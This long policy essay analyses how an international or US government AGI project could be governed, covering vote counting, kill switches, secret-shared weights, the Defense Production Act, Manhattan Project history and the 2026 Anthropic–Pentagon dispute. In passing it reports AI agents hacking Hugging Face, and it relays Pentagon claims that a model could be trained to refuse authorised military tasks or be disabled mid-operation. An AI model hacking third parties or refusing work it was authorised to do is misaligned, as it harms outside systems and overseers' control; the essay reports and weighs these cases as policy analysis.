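The 67.5% result is fragile, because the United States reaches two-thirds only if at least 22 of the 23 points go to companies. If the reserved 10% also carries no votes, 12 points are enough. It seems quite possible that the reserved share would carry no votes, since only countries with more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board, and MacAskill lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members. The United States could also pass two-thirds before the sales begin. If unsold equity carries no votes, it would start with at least 67.5%, and the developer would probably be chosen during that period.

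A different counting rule would reverse the result. If major decisions needed two-thirds of all equity, including non-voting shares, the United States would need another 14.7 percentage points. The other eight founders have 15 between them, so if they held equal stakes and nobody else voted, all eight would have to agree.

In MacAskill's summary of the plan, major decisions also need the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. That means six of the nine, so the United States would have to persuade five others whatever its share of the votes. The draft treaty omits this condition. Under the assumptions that give the United States 67.5% of the votes, the draft would let it choose the developer, release the weights and amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. The omission may be a mistake, since MacAskill presents the draft as a more detailed version of the same proposal, but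 only the treaty would bind states.

Intelsat's 1964 rule would avoid the problem. It counted only the votes in favor of a decision beyond those of the largest member, so nonvoting shares could not help the United States reach the margin. With the same 12.5-point margin, and with only founders voting, the United States would need support from founders holding five-sixths of the other founders' combined stake.

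However votes are counted, the other members could not act against the United States, even if it broke the agreement. They would hold at most 48% of the votes, which is too few even for an ordinary decision, and enforcing the agreement would take two-thirds.

### Could the other founders hold back the United States?

MacAskill wants at least a temporary monopoly, mainly to give the developer time to slow down during an intelligence explosion, a period when AI systems rapidly speed up AI research. He thinks pauses of a few months could make a great difference. A monopoly would also make the weights easier to secure and let the project favour less dangerous uses of AI. He also wants to prevent any single country from controlling superintelligence, which could lead to a world dictatorship.

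He prefers a coalition of democracies for this last purpose, because each country would fear losing power to the others and so demand checks. He adds that few democratic leaders want to become autocrats, so the median leader of a group is much less likely to want it than a single leader picked at random. But the median leader protects the group only if decisions depend on her vote. If the United States holds 52% of the vote, most decisions depend on the American government, whatever the median leader wants.

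The plan's physical controls would be a stronger check than its votes. Half of the computing would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. If the United States voted to carry on after the dangerous discovery on day 45, another founder could still shut the run down. But that founder would first have to learn what the engineers had found, and the plan does not give the founders their own inspectors.

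The organisation would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, six of whom would have to agree to decrypt them. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the newsletter edition of the plan, suggests a method called Shamir's Secret Sharing, which hides the key in a random curve and gives each founder one point on the curve. The curve's degree is chosen so that any six points determine the key, while five reveal nothing about it. A reply in a forum discussion of *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* proposes dividing the weights this way to address the worry that a joint project would spread the technology. Dividing the weights would reverse Intelsat's practice of giving members free use of the inventions that came out of its contracts.

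Dividing the weights protects a stored model better than a running one. Training or running a model normally requires usable weights, so once six founders had agreed, a working copy could be in an American data centre. The kill switches are partly meant for that situation. MacAskill admits that the United States might not accept them, and mentions a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. That would leave the American chips running. The draft treaty contains neither the kill switches nor the divided weights.

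MacAskill responds to concerns about American control by arguing that a plan the United States would reject is of no use. He calls the founding group unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but he thinks the likely alternative is American domination without any partners. This is a good reply if the alternative is an AGI project run by the United States alone, since even weak checks would be an improvement. It is less convincing when the plan is compared with regulated private development, where the United States might have no monopoly to control. MacAskill writes that the plan "allows the US to entrench its dominance in AI", and concentrated power is one of his main hesitations about preferring the plan to well-regulated companies.

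The other founders may also be able to demand more than he assumes. They could offer money, researchers and a secure supply of chips, or threaten to withhold chip-making equipment and close their markets to American AI. Forethought's study notes that the United States depends on its allies more for AGI than it did for satellites, and that even in 1964 the allies obtained a rule that kept it from deciding the most important matters alone. The other founders could lose this leverage once the United States owned enough chips or could make its own, so they would need to secure their terms at the start.

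Waiting for a renegotiation would be risky for the other founders. The draft treaty calls for permanent arrangements within five years of AGI or in 2045, whichever comes first. Intelsat's members renegotiated after their position had improved, but five years after AGI the other founders might have little bargaining power left.

MacAskill tentatively thinks an international project is the best feasible option, though he has become more hesitant since he first wrote the plan. He now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would lead companies to make AI pursue the goals they intend. Both changes reduce the value of the extra time a monopoly would provide, but they don't make American control less dangerous. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes most of this research as work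 in progress that Forethought does not currently plan to continue.

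## What would a US government AGI project combine?

A purely American AGI project would have no partner countries to persuade or outvote, so any check on the government would have to come from Congress, the courts or the companies that did the work. The two best-known calls for such a project leave most of those checks undecided, and they differ considerably in how much the government would take over.

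### Aschenbrenner's Project

People in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for superintelligence, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the government could set one up and secure it. The idea reached a wide audience in June 2024 through *IV. The Project*, an essay in the series *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. He predicted that the United States would have some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028, because officials would never leave so powerful a weapon to a start-up. Although his case was mainly a prediction, he also argued that the project was the only sane option.

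He makes this case partly because he doubts that private companies can keep their model weights from Chinese spies. He also expects competition to push companies to race through an intelligence explosion when they ought to slow down. His most distinctive reason is the chain of command: he argues that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful military weapon, and that democracies don't let company CEOs command their armed forces.

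Aschenbrenner thinks the government might deal with AI companies as the Pentagon deals with Boeing, or form a joint venture with them and the big cloud providers. He doesn't expect literal nationalisation, with researchers on the military payroll. In his account, the leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (his quotation marks), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would provide trillions of dollars. The merger would leave one main American builder, though he doesn't say whether the law would forbid new competitors.

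He would have the people who run the Project set the rules. He writes that regulation might work if AI advanced slowly, but that it could not keep up in a year when the situation changed every week. He imagines leaders deciding whether to delay the next training run by three months because safety tests look ambiguous, while intelligence reports say that China has stolen the weights. He wants a serious chain of command to make that choice and names no separate regulator that could make it instead.

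The government would also control how AGI was used at first. It would keep control of military uses permanently, but companies could sell civilian products once the world had stabilised, as Boeing used its work on bombers to build the 707 airliner. Someone would have to declare the danger over. The government is the obvious candidate, but it would lose its priority by doing so.

He says almost nothing about ownership. The Boeing comparison and a footnote both suggest that companies would keep much of what they developed. In the footnote, he says that companies make parts for nuclear weapons but may never possess a finished one, and he calls his Project unprecedentedly private by comparison. He doesn't say who would own the weights or how the partners would divide the income.

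Aschenbrenner wants Congress involved. Because Congress knew nothing of the Manhattan Project, he suggests that the Senate confirm key officials for this one. But he writes that hardly anyone has worked out how the checks and balances would function.

### The Commission's recommendation

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, released its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). The report's first recommendation was that Congress set up and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. All twelve commissioners voted to approve the report. It defines AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and adds that they would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. This is a much higher bar than the usual definition, because few people can do intellectual work at that level.

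Under the recommendation, Congress would give the executive branch money and broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. The defence secretary would also give AI equipment a "DX rating", the top priority in the system for defence orders, so that suppliers filled the programme's orders first.

The recommendation leaves open who would set the safety rules, who could use the finished system and who would own it. It also doesn't create a single builder, since the contracts could go to many competing companies. Despite its name, a programme that followed the text exactly could amount to a very large subsidy with priority access to chips.

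*Questions Unasked and Unanswered*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, found the terms "AGI" and "Manhattan Project" nowhere else in the 800-page report and suggested that the passage reads like an insertion. If it was inserted, that would explain the gaps, but the recommendation would be poor evidence that the Commission had studied what such a project would involve.

### From funding to ownership

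"Nationalisation" is a poor label for most of this, because a government can direct AI companies in several ways without owning them. The table lists forms of government involvement from lightest to heaviest.

| Form | Rule-setting | Building | Use | Benefit-holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding | Conditions on the money | Companies | Companies | Companies |
| Contracts | Terms covering the contracted work | Companies | Government, for what it buys | Companies, unless they sign rights away |
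| Compelled priority | No change | Companies, with government orders first | Government gets its orders sooner | Companies |
| Allocation of computing | Government decides who can train large models | Whoever receives the computing | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| Merger of laboratories | Probably the project's leaders | One merged laboratory | Government first, companies later | Shareholders, the government or both |
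| Outright ownership | Government | Government laboratory | Government | Government |

Only the last three forms could produce a sole builder, and ownership does so only if the government buys or closes every leading company.

Governments can also own part of a company. Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* describes proposals for "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that threatened public safety, and for non-voting shares, which would pass AI profits to citizens. A government that held both would earn money from products it might have to veto.

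Kim bases the proposal on the Tennessee Valley Authority, which Congress set up after rejecting Henry Ford's bid for a federal dam and factories on the Tennessee River. An AI version could own data centres and power plants and rent them to several developers, so the public would control the main input to AI development without owning any AI models.

The journalist Ackerman wants much more than that. Some readers took his October 2026 call for nationalisation as a plea to bail the companies out, so he followed it with *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), offering the owners "$20 and bus fare" in the subtitle. The US Constitution requires just compensation for property the government takes, so a lawful version would cost far more. Ackerman also objects that the AI industry is embedding itself in the security state. Public ownership alone would not solve that, because the security agencies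 are part of the government that would own the companies.

### Exclusivity without nationalisation

The Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, might let the president create a sole builder without buying a company or banning anyone from training. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, describes the possibility in a footnote. It would work roughly like this:

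1. The government signs a contract with one AGI project and declares the work necessary for national defence.
2. It compels cloud and chip companies to accept the project's orders.
3. It directs the largest data centres to serve the project.
4. Other developers can no longer find enough computing for a leading training run.

This exclusivity would be incomplete, because rivals could still legally train models. A company with better methods could train a strong model on the remaining computing power, and one with access to foreign data centres could move its training runs abroad. The Act would not settle who owned the result, which would depend on the contract in the first step.

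Some of the Act's powers are far better established than others. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the government regularly uses priority orders to buy defence goods, including software. The Act also authorises the president to make companies accept contracts and to "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary for national defence. The government used these broader powers in the Korean War to ration aluminium and copper between military and civilian production.

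The law firm Jones Walker notes that the allocation power has been largely untested since then. The precedent may not cover an AGI monopoly, because rationing copper still left some for civilian manufacturers, whereas the monopoly would take away the one input every rival needs. *A DPA for the 21st Century*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, describes the Act as one of the most important potential tools for governing AI but suggests keeping allocation for emergencies. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks a literal reading of the Act appears to permit the monopoly, but acknowledges that others dispute whether it would work in practice, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

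The government nearly tested part of this in February 2026. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to compel it under the Defense Production Act. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, argued that the law's ambiguities could support either side and that whether the government could compel Anthropic depended on exactly what it demanded. Some experts told the Associated Press that using the Act this way would be unprecedented and could bring legal challenges.

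The administration apparently dropped the threat within days, leaving the legal question open. Instead, it labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. Lawfare judged that the label went beyond what the law authorises.

On its broadest reading, the label would have stopped defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. A Lawfare discussion pointed out that these contractors include Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main cloud providers. The label would then have had the same effect on Anthropic as an allocation order has on a project's rivals. Rozenshtein called that reading effectively a death sentence. Anthropic survived and was still testing new models in October. But a government that treated every company except one this way could use its purchasing rules to create a sole builder, without a vote in Congress or compensation.

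### Regulator, owner and user at once

Outright government ownership would put all four powers under common control. The president would appoint, and could normally dismiss, the separate heads of the laboratory, the department that wrote its safety rules, and the Pentagon, which would probably be the laboratory's main user.

If the dangerous discovery on day 45 happened in a federal laboratory, an inspector from another department might order a halt, but the president could lift it alone. In the earlier variant, lifting a halt took five ministers. The president also commands the armed forces, which might want a model that can break into power stations.

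Aschenbrenner's Project would come close to this even if companies kept their shares. The government would decide when to pause, put its own uses first and supply most of the money. The remaining private owners might push for caution, but would more likely push for the civilian sales they had been promised.

A company under contract has more room to refuse the government than a government laboratory does. In February the Pentagon was dealing with a company that had its own conditions and could survive losing the business. Scientists in a government laboratory could object or resign, but the laboratory itself could not set terms for the government.

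Aschenbrenner would count this in favour of government ownership, because he thinks private executives should not decide what an elected government's military may do. He has a point, and a company can also set bad terms or drop good ones for a large enough contract. But someone who distrusts both the company and the government has a reason to keep them separate, so that neither can use a model dangerously without the other.

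### What the United States has done since 2025

In November 2025 President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, which his administration framed as a scientific effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, according to the legal research group LawAI. The White House order, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, but it sets up something closer to a shared research facility. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Executive Order Launches AI Genesis Mission* explains that the Energy Department is to combine federal supercomputers and other resources into one platform for six fields, including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors.

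The Genesis Mission does not restrict training elsewhere. Companies have given it computing. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer*, a Townhall opinion column from November 2026, put the commitments from several leading developers at $2.4 billion. Under the Defense Production Act route, the government would take such capacity by order.

Later steps mostly concerned use and rule-setting. None made anyone a sole builder or gave the government ownership of a leading AI company.

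| Step | Power it touches | Means |
|---|---|---|
| Genesis Mission, November 2025 | Building, for scientific AI | Federal computing platform |
| Pentagon agreements, May 2026 | Use | Contracts with eight AI companies |
| Order on advanced AI, June 2026 | Rule-setting, weakly | Voluntary access before release |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Rule-setting, weakly | Company pledges |
| Super Intelligence Force, October 2026 | Possibly rule-setting, later | Report and incident reporting |
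| Justice Department task force, November 2026 | Enforcement of existing law | Coordination of cases |

The May agreements put the companies' systems on the military's classified networks, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Under the June order, developers can voluntarily give the government access to a powerful new model before they release it to other trusted partners. SOFX's *Trump Signs AI Order Putting NSA at Center of Pre-Release Model Testing* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, the government's electronic intelligence service, uses classified tests to decide which models qualify. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days of access. Some in the industry pushed for 14 days, and the signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

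The accord followed an event much like one Aschenbrenner had predicted. He expected frightening demonstrations, perhaps of AI hacking critical systems by itself, to make officials ask for an AGI Manhattan Project. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The government's main response was to have the heads of six developers sign a voluntary agreement at the White House, whose terms include placing outside evaluators inside their laboratories. This suggests that such a warning need not lead to a merger, though one incident doesn't refute a forecast for 2027 or 2028, and Hugging Face is less critical than a power grid.

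Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force days after the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff. Despite its name, it will not function as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* adds that the administration is not presenting it as a conventional regulator.

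Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the force adopted its charter on 15 October and did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. The 120 days run until 12 February 2027. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that Clayton might also let the industry set up a body to regulate itself. AI developers would then largely set their own rules, which has the same flaw as a government laboratory inspecting itself.

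The force already brings two of the powers close together. According to Stan, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, is to build the system through which laboratories warn the government about breaches and other failures, so he would receive safety warnings about models that his own department uses. The force is also supposed to both assess AI's risks and keep the United States ahead, and Clayton has said that "the risk of not being first is high". Private companies still build and own the models, so they could refuse a government request, though events in February showed that refusing can harm a company.

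The Justice Department's task force will be the department's main contact with Clayton's group. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* explains that the task force will organise criminal and civil cases involving AI and advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Prosecutors can enforce existing law against AI companies, but that law sets no general limit on training.

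### Proliferation and self-regulation

The main safety argument for going further is that government control would keep dangerous AI in fewer hands. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence built by start-ups to reach dozens of rogue states, and *America's Superintelligence Project* claims that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. A government can vet and monitor researchers and defend data centres against attack.

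Aschenbrenner would extend this control abroad. The United States would offer other countries the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own projects and accept safety commitments. His models are the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that such nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that copying model weights requires no scarce material such as uranium. This makes the first leak more serious, which strengthens Aschenbrenner's case for security, but it also makes the treaty he wants harder to enforce.

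The objection is that a government cannot credibly regulate itself. Like the Authority with all four powers, it would set itself back by halting its own training run. It might lose a military advantage, and the officials who had championed the project would have to explain the delay. The cut from 90 days to 30 suggests that the government finds it hard to delay even private companies.

Foreign governments would face the same problem of trust. A country that gave up its own project would have to believe that the American one was safe and would stay peaceful, and its only assurance might come from the US government itself. A country that doubted this would have a reason to keep a project going in secret, so weak self-regulation could undo some of the gains against proliferation.

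Aschenbrenner replies that American institutions have restrained the military, which holds far more dangerous power than any company. The military could already seize control of the country, he says, but laws, courts and officers who would refuse illegal orders restrain it. He writes that AI companies' special governance structures, by contrast, collapsed the first time anyone tested them.

This is a strong reply to the fear of a coup, because officers can recognise an order to attack their own government. It would do little to stop a reckless training run. An order to continue past day 45 would probably be legal, so nobody would have a duty to refuse it, and in a secret project no outsider would know enough to sue. Hastings-Woodhouse therefore proposes that Congress give a board of technical experts binding authority over new training runs. The board would be much weaker if the president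 could dismiss its members for ordering a halt.

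## What changes when the builder also serves the military?

Unlike a laboratory under military command, a company under contract can refuse its military customer, as Anthropic did in February 2026. A separate supplier has three ways to respond to a use it opposes, and all three are weaker when the supplier and customer are under the same chain of command.

| What the supplier can do | Separate supplier | Supplier under its customer's command |
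|---|---|---|
| Set terms of use | Writes limits into the contract, which the customer can accept, bargain over or reject | Limits become internal policy, which the commander can change |
| Report misuse | Can go to legislators, courts or the press, as far as secrecy law allows | Reports go up to the officials responsible for the use |
| Stop delivery | Can withhold the next product | Withholding is disobedience; staff can resign, but the work goes on |

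These powers don't give a separate supplier control over armed force. The military can keep using what it already has and buy the rest elsewhere. Bostrom notes that when several companies build AGI and one declines to sell a harmful product, another may fill the gap. A refusal then causes little more than delay, expense and bad publicity.

If a sole builder refused a military request, nobody else could lawfully supply the product, so the refusal would be close to a veto. The builder's independence would then be a more valuable check, but also much harder for a government to tolerate.

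### How the Manhattan Project was run

The US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of building the atomic bomb in September 1942. Groves answered to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, and the army's chief of staff, George Marshall. Companies and universities did most of the work under contract. DuPont built the plutonium reactors, and the University of California operated the Los Alamos laboratory.

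The people in charge of building the bomb also helped decide how to use it. In spring 1945 Groves set up a committee of officers and project scientists to choose target cities. Stimson removed Kyoto from the list against Groves's wishes. Stimson also chaired the committee that advised using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Groves drafted the order of 25 July, which allowed the air force to drop the first bomb after about 3 August and further bombs as soon as the project had them ready, so the pace of production determined how soon they could be used. On 10 August, the day after the attack on Nagasaki, Groves reported that another bomb would be ready in about a week. Truman then ordered that there be no further atomic attacks without his express approval.

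Few outsiders knew enough to object. According to Bostrom, only a handful of congressional leaders knew the Manhattan Project existed, and they received very little information. As a senator, Harry Truman had investigated wartime spending and asked about the project's plants, but he stopped when Stimson asked him to. He learned the project's purpose only after Roosevelt's death in April 1945 made him president. Stimson and Groves gave him a full briefing on 25 April, 103 days before the attack on Hiroshima.

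In June 1945, seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, led by the physicist James Franck, objected to using the bomb in a surprise attack. Their Franck Report proposed demonstrating it in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of many countries. It argued that the United States would lose the world's trust and start an arms race if it attacked by surprise. Franck took the report to Washington but could not see Stimson, so he left it with Stimson's office. Historians have found no clear evidence that Stimson read it. Days later, four senior project scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer, advised that they saw no acceptable alternative to direct military use.

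Leo Szilard, one of Franck's co-authors, drafted a petition to Truman that 70 Chicago scientists signed in July. It went through Groves, who held on to it, and Truman apparently never saw it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat had left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany was not close to a bomb, but the work continued.

It is hard to say whether Franck was right about the demonstration, and Oppenheimer's panel gave his question some attention. But all official dissent had to go through people already running the project, and secrecy law blocked unofficial routes.

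Hastings-Woodhouse tries to fix this for a government AGI project. She proposes a dissent channel that would have to resolve scientists' concerns as well as record them. A representative would argue each case so that the scientist could stay anonymous. She would also protect whistleblowers who reasonably believed that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. For emergencies, she points to CRITIC, a US intelligence system that in its first year cut the time urgent warnings took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

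Franck needed someone outside the project with the authority to act on his report. It was in Stimson's office within about a day, so faster delivery wouldn't have helped.

### A civilian owner for the bomb

After the war, Congress transferred atomic weapons, the material in them and the factories that made them from the army to the Atomic Energy Commission, a body of five civilians. The transfer, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, took effect on 1 January 1947. The president appointed the commissioners with the Senate's consent, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw them. The commission could make weapons only with the president's consent, renewed at least once a year. The president could also order it to hand weapons to the armed forces.

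The armed forces soon asked for custody of the atomic bombs. Truman refused in July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, but in 1951, during the Korean War, he transferred nine complete bombs to the air force. President Eisenhower transferred many more, and by 1967 the military had custody of finished weapons.

Part of the reason was technical. Early bombs had removable nuclear cores, so the commission could keep the cores while the air force held the rest. Later designs sealed the core inside the weapon. The military also wanted weapons near its bombers and missiles, because a Soviet attack might leave no time to collect them.

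The United States still separates building nuclear weapons from using them. The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Energy Department, designs, makes and maintains the warheads, largely through contractors. The Defense Department supplies the missiles and aircraft and holds the deployed weapons. Only the president can authorise their use.

### What the division prevented

Civilian custody, while it lasted, made it harder for an officer to use a nuclear weapon without the president's approval. It also made the armed forces argue for each transfer, and it gave the president a second source of information. In 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman how few usable bombs the country had, which surprised him.

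It is less clear that the division prevented any nuclear attack. Truman had already restricted further use in August 1945, when the army still held the bombs. The United States also used no nuclear weapon in war after the military gained custody, though by then many weapons had electronic locks, which partly replaced the civilian guards.

The division did not prevent the arms race. The American stockpile grew from 13 weapons in 1947 to more than 31,000 in 1967. In October 1949 the commission's scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer, opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. In January 1950 Truman ordered the programme to go ahead. Four years later the commission revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one of the charges against him.

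This was common control, since the commissioners and the generals both answered to the president. The arrangement could stop a general who acted without the president, but not a president who wanted a weapon the builders opposed. A builder with its own controlling members might have been able to refuse. It is harder to say whether a builder should have that power over an elected president, a question that came up in practice in 2026.

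### Anthropic's two limits

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Anthropic's AI model, Claude, in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the policy for the Pentagon's version permitted offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. The policy always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon attacks people without human control.

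In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its limits and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Hegseth told the company that its concerns were understandable, but that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave it three days to agree.

Anthropic refused, and the government-wide ban followed on 27 February. Hegseth also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and in early March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk under two laws.

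Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. The company also argued that AI enables surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so a promise to obey the law would leave some of it unrestricted. Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies, and he offered to help it move to another supplier.

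Hegseth replied that the company was trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, warned that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during an operation. He also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders had told officials to call the company in real time if they needed an exception to its limits. This is probably the Pentagon's best point, because a commander who has to call a company during an attack has in effect given it a place in the chain of command. But the court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any operational role beyond enforcing its usage policy.

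Thayer (2026) makes a more general version of the Pentagon's case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful uses of its technology.

### Two courts, two laws

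Judge Rita Lin of the California court temporarily blocked the government's measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them in public, and that they had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The law behind this designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to compel Anthropic's services as essential to national security only days before he called it a threat. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

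The case over the other designation went to the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. In April its judges refused to suspend it while they considered the case. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" and did not want to manage military purchasing during a war.

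On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority held that the outcome depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". It reasoned that a company that trains restrictions into a model might also train it to refuse work the military considered authorised. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that FASCSA covers manipulation by "any person", not only an adversary. The majority also concluded that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the designation.

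The two courts saw some of the evidence differently. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals judges relied partly on two earlier episodes. In one, Claude would not answer questions from an agency's researchers. In the other, Anthropic said an operation would break its terms. Lin wrote that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial model and that Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. She also wrote that an executive had questioned one military operation, but that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to it.

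On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling had turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the court to agree to a rehearing because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

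The court had announced no decision by 20 November. Unless it has acted since, the Pentagon can, as of December 2026, exclude Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. Lin's permanent injunction still blocks the wider ban, so other federal agencies can use Claude and defence contractors can buy it for unrelated work.

The two sides have not moved closer in public. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, Michael called Anthropic "definitely" a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said its terms ruled out weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader set of restrictions than the two limits described in Lin's ruling.

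### How much a refusal could do

The court record suggests that Anthropic had less power over the military than either side's rhetoric implied. It could set terms of use only by contract and had no technical means of enforcing them. It could see neither the Pentagon's prompts nor the risk scores the system gave them, so it could hardly have reported misuse unless someone inside the department told it.

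Lin found it undisputed that Anthropic also could not alter or shut down a model once the military had deployed it. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that the military kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran after the ban. Anthropic's power was over the next model, which it could withhold or train to refuse certain tasks. The appeals court's majority worried about this kind of control, and Pentagon testing before deployment might not reveal every task a model had been trained to refuse.

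The refusal didn't leave the military without AI, either, since the Pentagon made agreements with eight companies in May. But it did make the dispute public and bring it before the courts. If the Pentagon had owned the laboratory, Hegseth could have dropped both limits with a memo, perhaps a secret one.

To refuse the military, a builder also needs other sources of income. Anthropic told the court that the full ban would cost it 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and several billion dollars in 2026. It could bear the risk because it had many other customers, and because Lin's order in March had shielded it from the widest part of the ban. On 19 November it raised $81.3 billion in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. A sole builder that depended on government money would have trouble refusing any government request,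 even if its charter declared it independent.

### The case for one command

The case for putting the builder under military command rests on speed, secrecy and elected officials' control over force. The Manhattan Project supports the speed argument. It tested a bomb less than three years after Groves took over, partly because he could commit money and materials to several methods at once, before knowing which would work. Separate bodies with their own lawyers would probably have taken longer.

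But much of that speed came from money and priority over other wartime work, which a government can also give a contractor. The army had planned to make the Los Alamos scientists officers but dropped the idea after leading physicists objected. The laboratory still met its goal with civilian staff.

Military command helps with secrecy by making it easier to vet people and punish leaks, but Klaus Fuchs and other spies inside the Manhattan Project still passed its designs to the Soviet Union. Keeping operations secret is also different from keeping the model secret, and can be done without commanding the builder. The Pentagon, for example, hid its use of Claude from Anthropic, a company it did not command.

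The argument for elected control, which Aschenbrenner also stresses, is the strongest of the three because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. If the limits on surveillance are too loose, Congress should tighten them. The need for elected control justifies letting the military reject a supplier's terms and choose another supplier, which Lin's ruling also permits. It doesn't justify owning a supplier or punishing it for refusing.

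With a sole builder, however, the military would have no other supplier. A private body might then be able to deny an elected government a decisive weapon during a war. Supporters of a separate sole builder have to answer this objection. The Pentagon had other suppliers during the Anthropic dispute, so that case doesn't answer it.

One solution would be a law requiring the builder to supply its model for uses Congress had authorised, with a court settling disputes. The builder would lose some of its power to refuse, though it could still refuse uses Congress had not authorised. The legislature would make the decision instead of the builder's executives or the commander who wanted the weapon. A court might be too slow in an emergency, so the law would have to specify whether the military could use the model while a case was pending.

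### Access without command

Most military needs concern access to a working model. They don't obviously require authority over the organisation that trains it.

| What the military needs | How it could get it without command |
|---|---|
| No risk of a cut-off during a war | A copy on its own systems that the supplier cannot switch off |
| Confidence that the model will follow orders | Its own tests before use, and a right to have the model adapted |
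| Secrecy about operations | A supplier that cannot see the prompts |
| Models for military tasks | Contracts that specify what the model must do |
| Early access to new models | Priority in deliveries |

Under its arrangement with Anthropic, the Pentagon already had the copy, the tests and the secrecy. Adapting the model is the hardest part. If a model refuses certain tasks because of how its developer trained it, the military may need the developer's help or its own copy of the weights to change that. Copies of the weights create a security risk, and a military that can retrain a model can also remove its safeguards, so an outside body would have to approve the changes.

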